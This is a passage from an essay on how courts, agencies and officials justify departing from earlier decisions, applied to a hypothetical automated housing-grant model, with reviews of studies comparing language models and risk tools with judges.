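The housing office could likewise keep the earlier grant but reject the officer's reasons for it. Suppose she wrote that savings never matter when someone faces eviction. The office might reply that savings do matter, but that the earlier applicant already owed his savings to his landlord. It could then refuse someone whose savings were free to spend, provided the earlier file records the debt.

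### When a high court overrules itself

In *Kimble et al. v. Marvel Entertainment, LLC* (2015), Stephen Kimble asked the U.S. Supreme Court to overrule *Brulotte*, a 1964 decision that made patent royalties unenforceable once the patent expires. Kimble had sold his patent for a toy that shoots foam string like Spider-Man's webs to Marvel's corporate predecessor, which agreed to pay him 3% of future sales with no end date. Marvel later relied on *Brulotte*, which Kimble wanted overruled partly because he thought it rested on bad economics.

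The Court was willing to assume that he was right about the economics, but it refused by six votes to three. It said respecting precedent means "sticking to some wrong decisions", because correct ones need no such support. To overrule a precedent, the Court needs a "special justification" beyond the belief that the earlier judges got it wrong. For example, later legal developments may have undermined the precedent, or it may have proved unworkable. Neither was true of *Brulotte*, which was simple to apply. The Court also thought people were especially likely to have relied on a rule about property and contracts. Kimble and the company had not known about *Brulotte* when they made their deal, so only other people's reliance counted.

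The British test sounds looser. Under the House of Lords' *Practice Statement (Judicial Precedent)* (1966), the court treats its earlier decisions as normally binding but may depart from one "when it appears right to do so". The UK Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the highest court in 2009, still follows it.

In practice, the judges rarely use the power. Burrows counts 14 cases in which the House of Lords openly used it and only three in which the Supreme Court had done so by March 2024. Reed explains that the justices do not depart from precedent just because they would decide the case differently today. If one panel could replace a reasonable view with another, a later panel could restore the original, and the question would never be settled. When a party asks the court to depart from precedent, at least seven justices hear the case instead of the usual five, partly to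 reduce the risk that the result depends on who is sitting.

Burrows mainly asks whether the earlier decision was clearly wrong and how much disruption overruling it would cause. Disruption matters because overruling changes the law for past events as well as future ones. In *Kimble*, the US Supreme Court said it was especially reluctant to overrule a decision about what a statute means, because Congress can correct any mistake. Burrows doubts that this should hold British judges back, because Parliament seldom has time for technical corrections and can always reverse the court's decision if it disagrees.

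Courts don't always admit that they are overruling a precedent. Burrows lists several cases in which British judges rejected one of their own court's decisions without mentioning the Practice Statement. One of these cases, in 2018, saved the tax authority around £4–5 billion in interest. Burrows was one of the authority's lawyers, yet he doubts that the earlier decision was clearly wrong. He wants judges to say openly when they overrule a precedent, partly because citing the Practice Statement leads them to address the criteria for using it.

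In June 2026 the Supreme Court openly and unanimously overruled its 2014 decision in *Cheshire West*, as Solicitors Journal's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West in landmark deprivation of liberty ruling* reports. The 2014 test for whether care arrangements deprived someone of liberty was whether the person was under continuous supervision and control and not free to leave. In a passage quoted in Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty*, two of the justices identified the error and gave a reason to correct it, concluding that correction was important for applying human rights properly and for developing the law. According to the conclusions reproduced in Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West*, the 2014 test had itself departed from a longstanding approach that weighed several factors.

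### When an agency changes policy

American agencies can change course more easily than the Supreme Court can. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Fox Television Stations, Inc., et al* (2009). For years the Commission, which regulates broadcasting, had treated a swear word used only as an expletive as indecent only if the speaker repeated it. In 2004 it announced that a single use could be enough, and it later applied this policy to two awards shows that Fox had broadcast. A lower court set the decision aside, relying partly on a rule that an agency must show why its original reasons no longer settle the matter and why the new policy is at least as good as the old one.

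The Supreme Court rejected that rule by five votes to four. An agency may not depart from a policy silently, and it must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position. It also needs good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove that they are better than the reasons for the old one. It is enough that the new policy is lawful and that the agency believes it is better, which the Court was prepared to infer from the agency's conscious change of course.

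An agency has to explain more if its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict its earlier ones, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy. The Commission met the test. It had declared its earlier rulings "no longer good law" and did not penalise Fox for the broadcasts, which aired before the change.

In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court held that the Labor Department had not adequately explained a rule reversing its decades-old position on overtime pay for some car dealership employees. Dealers had arranged pay around the old position, and the department had given almost no reasons for the change.

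The U.S. Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) divides the test into two questions: whether the agency changed an existing policy and, if so, whether it showed that it knew this and gave good reasons. The Food and Drug Administration had refused to let several companies sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes, and they complained that it had demanded things its guidance had not led them to expect. The Court unanimously held that the agency had not improperly changed its position on scientific evidence, on comparisons between flavours or on types of device. On scientific evidence, for instance, the guidance had discussed many kinds of study without committing the agency to a clear test, and such vague guidance leaves an agency less to depart from.

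However, the agency had called the companies' marketing plans critical, then decided "for the sake of efficiency" not to evaluate them. It did not contest before the Supreme Court that this was an error, but argued that the error made no difference because it had rejected other companies with very similar plans. The Court sent that question back to the lower court. An office that automates its decisions could easily make the same mistake, for instance by telling applicants that a letter from their landlord is critical, then scoring them with a model that has no input for one.

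The housing applicant would struggle to show that there was an existing policy, since a single grant by one officer hardly amounts to one. Her case would be stronger if officers had for years paid people who faced eviction and had savings like hers, because the office would then have changed a settled practice when it introduced the model.

### When an official decides one application

The applicant's complaint is closer to a rule in English planning law about single earlier decisions. Planning inspectors decide appeals against councils' refusals of permission to build. In *North Wiltshire District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that an inspector may disagree with another inspector's earlier decision on a similar case, but must first consider the importance of consistency and give reasons for departing from the earlier decision.

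As a practical test, Lord Justice Mann suggested that the inspector ask whether deciding the case in a particular way would necessarily mean disagreeing with a critical aspect of the earlier decision. If it would, she has to weigh that decision and explain why she disagrees. A sentence or two may be enough if the inspectors differ about whether a building is attractive, but other disagreements need a fuller explanation. If the earlier case differs in a relevant way, consistency usually doesn't require her to mention it.

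Officials must sometimes take an earlier inconsistent decision into account even if nobody mentioned it. In *DLA Delivery v Baroness Cumberlege* (2018), a minister decided two appeals weeks apart and took opposite views on whether the same local planning policy was out of date. The parties to the later appeal had not relied on the earlier decision, but the Court of Appeal held that the minister had acted unlawfully by failing to take it into account.

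If the same rule applied to housing grants, the office would have to look at the earlier file and explain why it now takes a different view, because refusing the applicant means disagreeing with the earlier officer about whether an eviction notice outweighs savings above 2,000 euros. The office would be free to disagree and would not need the special justification that *Kimble* demands.

### Sentences outside the guidelines

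American federal judges start from sentencing guidelines that partly summarise past decisions. The US Sentencing Commission publishes these guidelines, which give a range of sentences for each combination of offence and criminal record. It based many of the ranges on data from thousands of earlier sentences, but tied the ranges for drug offences to the minimum sentences set by Congress.

In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the guidelines recommended 30 to 37 months in prison for a man who had sold ecstasy as a student. He had voluntarily left the drug ring, finished his degree and started a business, and the judge gave him 36 months of probation instead. An appeal court held that such a large difference required extraordinary circumstances. The Supreme Court rejected that requirement and the use of a mathematical formula to decide how strong a judge's reasons must be. A judge must calculate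 the range correctly, consider the individual defendant and explain the sentence. A large difference from the range needs a more significant justification than a small one.

The guidelines used to list circumstances in which judges could go outside the range, and called a sentence on one of these grounds a "departure". The Commission removed most of these provisions in an amendment that took effect in November 2025. Judges now calculate the range and then consider broader factors set by Congress, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's history. They can still take account of the circumstances that the old provisions covered. They also still have a statutory duty to give specific reasons for a sentence outside the range.

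A housing office could require stronger reasons for bigger departures from its past decisions. If officers had approved nine in ten applicants with the same key facts, refusing the next such applicant would need a fuller explanation than if they had approved only half.

### What explanation methods can supply

These rules vary in strictness, but they usually require a decision-maker who departs from an earlier decision to notice it and identify either a relevant difference or something wrong with it. An agency changing policy can instead give good reasons for the new policy. Anyone who changes an established rule or policy usually also has to consider the people who relied on it, although reliance hardly matters in sentencing.

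The table shows how far the methods already described could supply these elements for the housing refusal.

| Method | Notices the earlier grant? | Gives a relevant difference or an error? | Deals with reliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | No | No, it names savings, which both applicants had | No |
| Counterfactual explanation | No | No, for the same reason | No |
| Case-based justification | Yes, if the grant is in the case base | It can list differences but cannot show that the grant was wrong | No |
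| Reasons written by a language model | Only if the office supplies the file | It can assert either, whether or not it is true | Only if the office supplies the facts |

The housing model fails at the first step because it scored the applicant without any record of the earlier grant. Under the test in *Fox*, adding a sentence to the letter would not fix this. The U.S. Supreme Court inferred that the Commission believed in its new policy because the Commission had changed course consciously. A court could not infer the same about the housing office, because nobody there consciously decided to give savings more weight than the officer did.

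Training a model on past decisions doesn't solve this problem. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2025) compares training data to precedent because both let past examples guide new decisions. Past examples do guide a trained model, but it can learn a general pattern from thousands of grants without being able to identify the one that conflicts with today's refusal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on building collections of earlier decisions to guide AI systems. A system that searched such a collection before deciding could at least find the conflicting grant.

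Timing can also determine whether one decision binds another. In Di Florio and colleagues' formal theory, two cases decided on the same day or in the same week can count as simultaneous, so neither binds the other. A court cannot follow a decision before its reasons are released. If the housing office scores 500 applications overnight, none can serve as a precedent for the rest, but the office could still compare the results before it sends any letters.

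Once someone has found the earlier grant, the office can use feature attributions and counterfactuals to identify which part of the model's calculation it has to defend, but these methods don't show how to defend it.

A case-based method can show that the refusal conflicts with the grant, but the office would still have to show that the grant was a mistake or announce a new policy. The formal theory offers little help with that choice because Di Florio and colleagues deliberately leave open when a court may overrule itself, which is the question *Kimble* and the Practice Statement address.

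A language model with both files could easily write that the earlier officer had misread the applicant's savings, or that the office had since tightened its policy. Either reason might be adequate if true. But someone has to check the old file for a misreading, and only someone with authority over the policy can tighten it. If the office announced the new policy only after the applicant had gone to court, American judges would probably not accept it as a reason for the original refusal.

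The office could not use any of these methods to find out who had relied on its earlier practice. Suppose a tenants' charity had seen people with savings receive grants and advised its clients to keep their money for a deposit. A client who followed this advice instead of clearing her rent arrears would have a fair complaint if the office changed the rule without warning. The office could apply the new rule only to applications made after a certain date, much as the Commission declined to penalise earlier broadcasts.

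### Differing from a colleague

None of these rules would help the applicant if her only complaint were that a housing officer would have said yes. The law seldom requires officials to justify differing from what a colleague would have decided. A colleague who has not decided the case has given no reasons to answer, and a disappointed applicant could nearly always imagine a more generous officer. Legislatures also leave many decisions to officials because those decisions call for judgement, and courts usually accept that reasonable people may reach different answers.

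The UK Supreme Court explained in 2016 that High Court judges in England must follow the courts above them, and should generally follow each other's decisions but may decline to if there is a powerful reason.

The office does not owe someone a special justification merely because the model refused her when an officer would have paid her. If it did, the law would hold the model to a stricter standard than it applies to a second officer, which is the kind of double standard that Zerilli and colleagues object to.

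But a model can replace every officer at once. If one officer in ten is strict about savings, most applicants will never meet her, whereas a model that is just as strict could decide every application. That is more like a new policy than a difference between colleagues, and under *Fox* an agency has to know that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the change. The office could check for such a change by running old applications through the model before using it on new ones. If the model would have refused 300 of the last 1,000 applications the office granted, using it would change the office's policy, even if nobody intended that, and the office should be ready to defend the change before it refuses anybody.

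## When a model's outcome differs from a human's

If the housing model would refuse 300 of 1,000 applications that officers granted, the change in policy might or might not be an improvement, depending largely on what the model learned to do.

When a model trained only to copy officers' decisions reaches a different decision from an officer, the difference isn't always an error by the model. The model learns what many officers usually do, so its decision may differ from that of an officer who misread a file or was unusually generous.

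*Artificial intelligence and real decisions* describes an older system that learned from past judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and predicts new ones with 79% accuracy, where accuracy means agreement with the Court. The other 21% count as the system's mistakes even if the Court got some of those cases wrong, so this kind of test could never show that a model had improved on the judges. Disagreement is also weak evidence against a model when the judge follows no consistent rule. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) examines whether simple rules can capture judges' bail decisions, and when no reasonable rule fits them.

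If the housing model instead learned from what happened to past applicants, some of its departures may correct officers' mistakes. It might have found, for example, that people with a certain level of savings nearly always managed to move without help.

The model may also be designed for a different aim. Officers might give grants to the people in greatest need, while the model selects those for whom a grant is most likely to prevent homelessness. Some people in great need would lose their homes even with a grant, so the two selections will often differ even when neither is wrong. The office has to justify the new aim before it can call these departures improvements.

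People can easily move from predicting facts to judging what should be done without noticing. *Judging facts, judging norms* points out that courts use factual predictions about reoffending to reach normative judgments about bail, sentencing and probation. A prediction that someone has a 30% chance of reoffending may be correct, but it doesn't settle whether he should go to prison. Likewise, even if a model predicted perfectly who can pay for a move, the office would still have to decide whether a family facing eviction should have to spend its savings on one.

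### Models that follow the law more closely than judges

Language models do not fit any of these descriptions neatly, because developers train them on enormous amounts of text rather than on one court's decisions or their consequences. So whether a departure counts as an error depends on the standard researchers choose. Posner and Saran chose legal correctness, and repeated two experiments in which American federal judges had seemed to pay little attention to the law.

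The first was the appeal of the general convicted of aiding war crimes. They gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination of general and precedent. Like the law students, GPT-4o responded to the precedent and not to the general's remorse. It mentioned the precedent in 99% of its rationales and the statute in 76%, compared with 61% and 34% for the judges.

A model can cite a precedent without following it. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 49 of 50 runs when precedent supported conviction, and still upheld it in about three-quarters of runs when precedent supported acquittal. Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o is biased towards upholding convictions, perhaps because appeal courts uphold most of the decisions they review. When they repeated the experiment with the same settings, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed, so a single disagreement between GPT-4o and a judge could be due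 to chance.

The trial judgment was too long for GPT-4o, so it worked from its own summaries of the judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran also tried four newer models that could read the documents in full, each at two settings. The model favoured the sympathetic general in three of these eight tests, the unsympathetic general in one, and neither in four. Posner and Saran suggest that the summaries had removed the sympathetic details. This seems doubtful, because by their own account those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

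They also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge. When they told it that real judges consider sympathy, it mentioned the general's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. They then asked it to reason as a legal realist in the version where precedent supported convicting the sympathetic general, and it added some policy arguments but again upheld the conviction.

In the second study, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the car-accident case, in which the judges had to choose between the law of a state that capped damages and that of one that did not. They ran each of the case's eight versions 25 times and also tried other models. The table shows how often each followed the law as the original researchers understood it.

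| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 and the judges scored similarly for very different reasons. GPT-4.1 was right every time under South Dakota's flexible standard and wrong every time under Wyoming's simple rule. It seems to have always applied the law of the state where both people lived. An office could find and correct a consistent error like this fairly easily. The judges' departures followed no simple pattern, so the same correction would not work for them.

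### Error, discretion or justice

Posner and Saran are reluctant to conclude that GPT-5 is the better judge. They argue that South Dakota's standard leaves judges some discretion. If so, GPT-5 got a perfect score partly because it consistently used that discretion the way the researchers expected.

In other departures, the judges may have been trying to do justice by sparing the injured passenger the cap. Posner and Saran note that 14 state supreme courts have struck down similar caps. The Kansas Supreme Court did so in 2019, soon after the judges took part in the experiment, though it relied on the right to a jury trial rather than fairness to the injured. Judges who avoided the cap were therefore resisting a law that many other judges also found objectionable.

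The law's wording seems to have affected how far the judges departed from it. They applied the cap 8 percentage points less often than the law required under the Wyoming rule, and 17 points less often under the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran suggest that the vaguer South Dakota standard made departures easier to hide. If a judge hides a departure made for the sake of justice, it is hard to distinguish from a misreading of the test, and the losing driver cannot challenge a moral argument that the judge never made.

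GPT-4o decided the war-crimes appeal much as law students had, and Posner and Saran argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than professionals, unless students are better judges too. This doesn't follow, because the experiment tested little beyond the ability to ignore a defendant's irrelevant remorse. Students could be better at that and worse at most other parts of a judge's job. The car accident case gives Posner and Saran's doubts more support, since many people would want a judge to notice how the cap affects the victim.

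The housing office could face the same choice. Suppose its rules exclude anyone who received a grant in the past year, but officers have quietly paid such applicants when a child was seriously ill. A model that applies the rules exactly will refuse them. The office could still decide that the officers were right, even though the model follows the rules more closely than they did. It would then do better to write the exception into the rules than to rely on the model to learn it.

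### Being close to the average judge

When no rule fixes the right answer, researchers sometimes compare a model with the average human decision. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) did this for criminal sentences, comparing GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases involving rape and violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did, and every model came closer to the judges' average than the judges themselves did.

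The study acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. It treats the judges' average as a minimal standard and argues that a model closer to that average than the judges are is also closer to any plausible correct answer. This is wrong. Suppose five judges impose sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years. Their average is 8 years, and their sentences differ from it by an average of 2.4 years. A model that always gives 9 years differs from it by one year. But if the correct sentence is 5 years, the model is off by 4 years, while the judges are off by an average of 3.4.

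Individual judges will always vary around their collective average, so any model that stays near the middle will beat most of them on this test. The result is better read as evidence of consistency, which matters because a sentence should not depend heavily on which judge hears the case. If a model departs from one unusually harsh judge and agrees with most of that judge's colleagues, the harsh judge should explain the difference. However, if the colleagues are all too harsh, the model will also be too harsh.

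### One answer where people give many

Consistency can also be a fault when the law deliberately leaves room for judgement. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, studied reasonableness, the legal standard courts use to decide, for example, how quickly a shop should clean up a spill. They put 25 questions to 500 people recruited online and to 26 models. They asked about half of the people what amount was reasonable and the rest what amount was ideal. They asked the models only for the reasonable amount, and repeated each question 20 times.

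Patel and colleagues found that the models broadly tracked human opinion, but some of the median answers were far apart:

| What is a reasonable amount? | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government can detain an immigrant before deportation | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a police traffic stop takes | 12 | 15 |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
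| Months an employer can stop a former employee working for a competitor | 6 | 12 |

On these questions, the models' answers were more favourable to governments and companies. Across all 25, they were also slightly closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older or more educated. Patel and colleagues call these findings preliminary, partly because they did not design the questions to detect such leanings.

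The largest gap may have a simpler cause, which is that the models were repeating the time limit in the statute. American immigration law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order. The models' answer is a good one if "reasonable" means what the law currently allows, but it gives the government far too long if the word means what ordinary people would accept. We can't tell from the disagreement alone which meaning is right.

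On most questions, people's answers also varied much more than the models'. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, the models almost always answered 24 hours. Patel and colleagues describe this as treating a standard as if it were a rule. If a decision under the housing rules depended on whether it was reasonable to expect an applicant to spend her savings, officers would probably disagree about the amount, while a model might use one figure. Applicants would be treated more equally, but if the figure was too low, none of them would have the chance of getting a more generous officer.

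### Predicting who will miss court

The strongest historical case for preferring a model's judgement comes from bail decisions in New York City. Judges there decided whether to jail people before trial, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to return to court. The task suited a model unusually well because the law already defined the aim and courts recorded who came back.

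In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on what defendants did after release, then simulated using its predictions to decide whom to jail. In the simulations, crime fell by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court, but the simulated gains extended to violent crime. The model could achieve these gains while also reducing racial disparities.

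If these figures are right, many of the model's departures from the judges' decisions were improvements by the law's standard. But no court released anyone on the model's advice, and the simulation had to deal with a gap in the records.

### The defendants whom judges jailed

Courts learn how released defendants behave, but not how jailed defendants would have behaved. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome.

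Suppose judges see 1,000 defendants, jail 300 and release 700, of whom 100 miss their court date. Nobody knows how the 300 would have behaved. Now suppose a model would keep the number in jail the same but swap 100 people, jailing 100 whom the judges released and releasing 100 whom they jailed. The records show that 40 of the people it would jail did miss court. For the people it would release, there are only predictions, so the result of the swap depends on an unknown number:

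| How many of the 100 newly released would miss court | Total missing court after the swap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 70 |
| 40 | 100 |
| 60 | 120 |

The model might predict that 10 of the 100 jailed defendants would miss court, because released defendants with similar records nearly always came back. The swap would then prevent 30 missed court dates. But the judges may have jailed these 100 for unrecorded reasons, such as a remark in court about leaving the state. If 40 of them would have missed court, the swap would prevent no missed dates, and if 60 would have, it would add 20. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that estimates which ignore such information "may be badly biased".

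Chance largely determines which judge hears a case, and Kleinberg and colleagues used this to reduce the problem. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and a strict judge releases 700 of a similar 1,000. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 900 and have the model choose another 200 to jail. The lenient judge released the remaining 700, so researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 700. If fewer of the model's 700 missed court, the model chose better than the strict judge. Researchers still do not know how the 100 people whom even the lenient judge jailed would have behaved, so any proposal to release people like them rests on assumptions.

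The housing office has the reverse problem. It can find out whether refused applicants managed to move without help, but not whether the people who received grants would have managed without them. When the model refuses 300 applicants whom officers paid, the office has no record of what would have happened if officers had refused them too. It could learn more by comparing the outcomes of applicants handled by generous officers and by strict ones, provided that files go to officers at random.

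### What judges know and what they want

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, express the difference between a model's prediction and a judge's in symbols:

model's prediction = f(X)

judge's prediction = g(X, U, ε)

Here *X* is the recorded information, such as age and criminal history, and f and g are the ways the model and the judge turn information into a prediction. *U* is relevant information that the model never receives, such as a gang tattoo or an expression of remorse. ε stands for influences on the judge that have little or no bearing on risk, such as tiredness. A judge who disagrees with a model may therefore know something relevant that the model doesn't, or may just be tired, and the court's records can look the same either way. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that comparisons between models and judges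 have produced mixed results.

Judges may also disagree with a model because they have a different aim. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, consider whether the judges' choices reflected preferences or unrecorded information rather than bad predictions. Posner and Saran note that many New York judges considered public safety and the seriousness of the charge, although the bail law was meant to exclude both. In that case the judges, rather than the model, had adopted a different aim and owed a defence of it. Posner and Saran defend them by arguing that judges who bend a statute can prevent absurd or unpopular results. But a defendant jailed on a ground the legislature had ruled out would have good reason to reject that defence.

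A later paper, Rambachan's *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), makes a more cautious claim about the judges' mistakes. It sets out when researchers can tell systematic mistakes from differences in preferences or information, and develops a statistical test for such mistakes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* quotes his estimate that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about the risk of misconduct. The other judges may make them too. The estimate supports the view that some of the model's departures would have been improvements, but it doesn't show which ones.

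### Whether better accuracy justifies a refusal

Suppose the housing office overcomes these problems by paying independent assessors to check the finances of 1,000 applicants. The assessors find that officers correctly judged whether an applicant could pay for a move in 850 cases, and the model did so in 900. The office might then tell the refused applicant that the model is right more often than its officers, and that this justifies following the model when the two disagree.

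The office should first check what the accuracy figure means. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out, if fewer than 5% of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody will is more than 95% accurate but useless. Researchers therefore often use the area under the curve, which is the probability that a tool gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen person who reoffends than to a randomly chosen person who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In one review of six American pretrial tools, this measure ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Even at 0.73, a tool would give the higher score to the wrong person in about one pair in four.

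Overall accuracy also says little about the cases in which a model and a human disagree. The assessors' results might break down like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Officer right | 800 | 50 |
| Officer wrong | 100 | 50 |

The officer and the model disagree in 150 cases, and the model is right in 100 of them. So although the model is right 90% of the time overall, it is right only two-thirds of the time when it disagrees with the officer. An applicant whom the model refuses and an officer would have paid should be told the two-thirds figure, because the 90% figure makes the refusal look much more likely to be right than it is.

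Two-thirds is still better than one-third, and following the model would reduce the number of mistakes from 150 to 100. That is a good reason to adopt the model as a policy, but it isn't a reason specific to this applicant. The office could have cited the same figures if the model had awarded her a grant, and they include nothing about her savings, her children or her eviction notice. *Precision justice* describes risk tools as comparing a person with the combined records of others "like" them. The applicant may want to say that she differs from those people in a way that matters.

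Defenders of the model can reply that officers generalise too. An officer who believes that people with more than 2,000 euros can pay for a move has learned this from other applicants. A patient has a good reason to take a drug that helps 70% of people with his condition, even though nobody knows whether it will help him. If every judgement about an individual relies on experience of others, it is hard to justify accepting 50 extra mistakes just because an officer's reasons sound more personal. The applicant would also have had reason, before she applied, to prefer the decision-maker that was less likely to get her case wrong.

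This is a convincing reply to anyone who thinks statistics can never justify a decision about one person, but it is less convincing to the applicant, who needs a reason she can dispute. If an officer says her savings show she can pay, she can prove that she owes the money to her landlord. If the office says only that its model is right 90% of the time, no fact about her life can contradict it. The patient can tell his doctor about an allergy, and the doctor will reconsider regardless of what the trial found. The office could do something similar by telling the applicant which facts the prediction relied on and considering any facts the model did not have.

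Accuracy does not help assessors choose between the model's decision and the officer's when both are based on the same facts. The finding in both may be that the applicant could just about afford to move, but the officer may also believe that a family with children should not have to use its last savings to avoid homelessness, and checking a bank account cannot settle whether that belief is right.

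Even where the disagreement is factual, the model may be more accurate than the officers on average but less accurate in cases like hers. Suppose 30 of the 150 disagreements involved people with eviction notices, and the model was right in only 10 of those 30. The office would still make fewer mistakes by always following the model than by always following its officers. It would make even fewer by following the officers when someone faces eviction and the model otherwise, so its own figures would be a reason to pay her.

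## Does a duty to give reasons change decisions?

If the housing office lets officers overrule the model when someone faces eviction, it will probably ask them to write down why. Lawyers have long believed that writing reasons improves decisions. American judges say that some opinions "won't write", meaning that a result can seem right until the judge tries to defend it on paper. Writing reasons could not have improved the verdicts in the war-crimes experiment because, as Liu (2016) points out in *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior*, the judges wrote them after reaching a verdict, when it was too late to change it.

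### Writing before deciding

Liu, a legal scholar, tested what happens when judges write their reasons before deciding a case. In 2016 he gave 145 judges from Zhejiang province a case in which three men robbed a woman in her car. She chased their motorcycle to get her money back and hit it, and one of the men later died. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in self-defence or committed manslaughter. About half also read that she was a government official and that the stolen cash was a bribe she had solicited the same day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, which had no bearing on whether she had defended herself lawfully.

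Some judges decided straight away, some had to write their reasons first, and some had to wait a minute before they could enter a decision. Their average sentences were:

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide straight away | 2.04 years | 0.74 years | 1.30 years |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 years | 0.62 years | 0.34 years |
| Wait a minute first | 0.98 years | 0.65 years | 0.33 years |

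The bribe made a large difference to judges who decided straight away and a much smaller one to those who first wrote reasons or waited. But each group had fewer than 30 judges, and the evidence that writing or waiting reduced the bribe's effect is weaker than it looks in the table. The reduction was significant only at the 10% level for writing and just missed that level for waiting. The published article, Liu (2018), *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, draws the firmer conclusion that judges who wrote first were significantly less affected by information that made them dislike the defendant, and that a forced pause had a similar effect.

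If waiting a minute works about as well as writing reasons, the benefit probably comes from thinking again and not from the writing itself. The judges' confidence fits this explanation. Those who decided straight away were 72% confident on average, compared with 64% for those who wrote first and 66% for those who waited. Liu suspects that the extra time made judges doubt their first reaction. An office that only wanted better decisions could therefore make its officers wait instead of writing reasons, but applicants would then receive no reasons that they could dispute.

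Writing first did not make judges ignore differences that mattered. Liu gave the same judges a theft case and told some of them that the defendant had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which is a ground for a longer sentence under Chinese law. Those judges gave sentences about a year longer than the others did, whether they decided straight away, wrote first or waited. This is encouraging for the housing office, which wants its officers to consider an applicant's savings but ignore her manner on the telephone.

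Whether writing helps is less clear when the law itself seems harsh. In another of Liu's experiments, a poor man was taking his pregnant wife to hospital on a motorcycle after her waters had broken, and he injured someone on the way. The law required him to pay more than he could easily afford. Of the judges who wrote their reasons first, 24 of 37 ordered him to pay in full, compared with 14 of the 44 who gave their verdict first. Liu rightly describes the judges who wrote first as more law-abiding, but whether they decided better depends on whether judges should ever soften a rule for someone in the man's position.

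Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, designed four experiments around this conflict between formal rules and fairness. They say earlier studies examined how giving reasons affects judges' biases, but not how it affects their willingness to depart from a rule in a hard case. Liu's motorcycle experiment comes close to testing the latter. Katz and Zamir also wanted to know whether a court that bends a rule once, for good reason, will then bend it in an easy case, and whether having to give reasons affects this. The housing office has a similar worry about the officers who quietly paid applicants with seriously ill children. If these officers had to write reasons, they might stop making these payments, or they might write the exception down and make it available to everyone.

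Some of Liu's other results suggest that arguing a case through may not be what changes judges' minds. In one experiment, judges had to define a difficult, unrelated legal term before deciding the case. This moved their decisions in a similar direction, though the effect was only marginally significant. Perhaps writing reasons works partly by reminding judges that they are doing law. Telling judges that other people would read their decisions made no detectable difference, so an audience may matter less than lawyers assume. But that experiment was small, and the judges knew they would remain anonymous, whereas a housing officer usually signs her letters.

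### Where writing reasons did little

In a larger study, *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018) found a much smaller effect. They wrote to all 667 professional judges at Sweden's municipal courts and to 738 lay judges, who are members of the public sitting alongside professionals. They described a witness to an assault who had recently served two years in prison for weapons offences, and asked how far his conviction counted against his credibility. Some judges first had to list reasons why the conviction would matter and reasons why it would not.

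Among the 239 professional judges who replied, 24% of those who answered directly thought the conviction counted at least somewhat against the witness, compared with 21% of those who listed reasons. Seven of those who answered directly, and none of those who listed reasons, thought it counted clearly or strongly against him. Among the 372 lay judges, listing reasons made no noticeable difference (37% versus 38%). Zenker and colleagues calculate an 87% probability that listing reasons had some effect on the professional judges, and call this "at best weak evidence".

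Most of the judges dismissed the conviction anyway, so there was little bias to remove. Zenker and colleagues also excluded anyone who ignored the instruction to list reasons, which may have left more conscientious people in the group that listed reasons and exaggerated the effect. And they did not establish beforehand how relevant the conviction was, so a judge who gave it less weight after listing reasons had not necessarily reached a better answer.

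The kind of bias also seems to matter. Chen and Libgober (2023), in *Do Administrative Procedures Fix Cognitive Biases?*, compared giving reasons with weighing costs against benefits in figures, both of which American agencies have to do when they make regulations. They tested how each affected three common biases in a nationally representative sample of ordinary citizens. People take more risks to avoid a loss than to secure an equivalent gain, pay too little attention to the size of a benefit or cost, and prefer policies that they think come from their own party.

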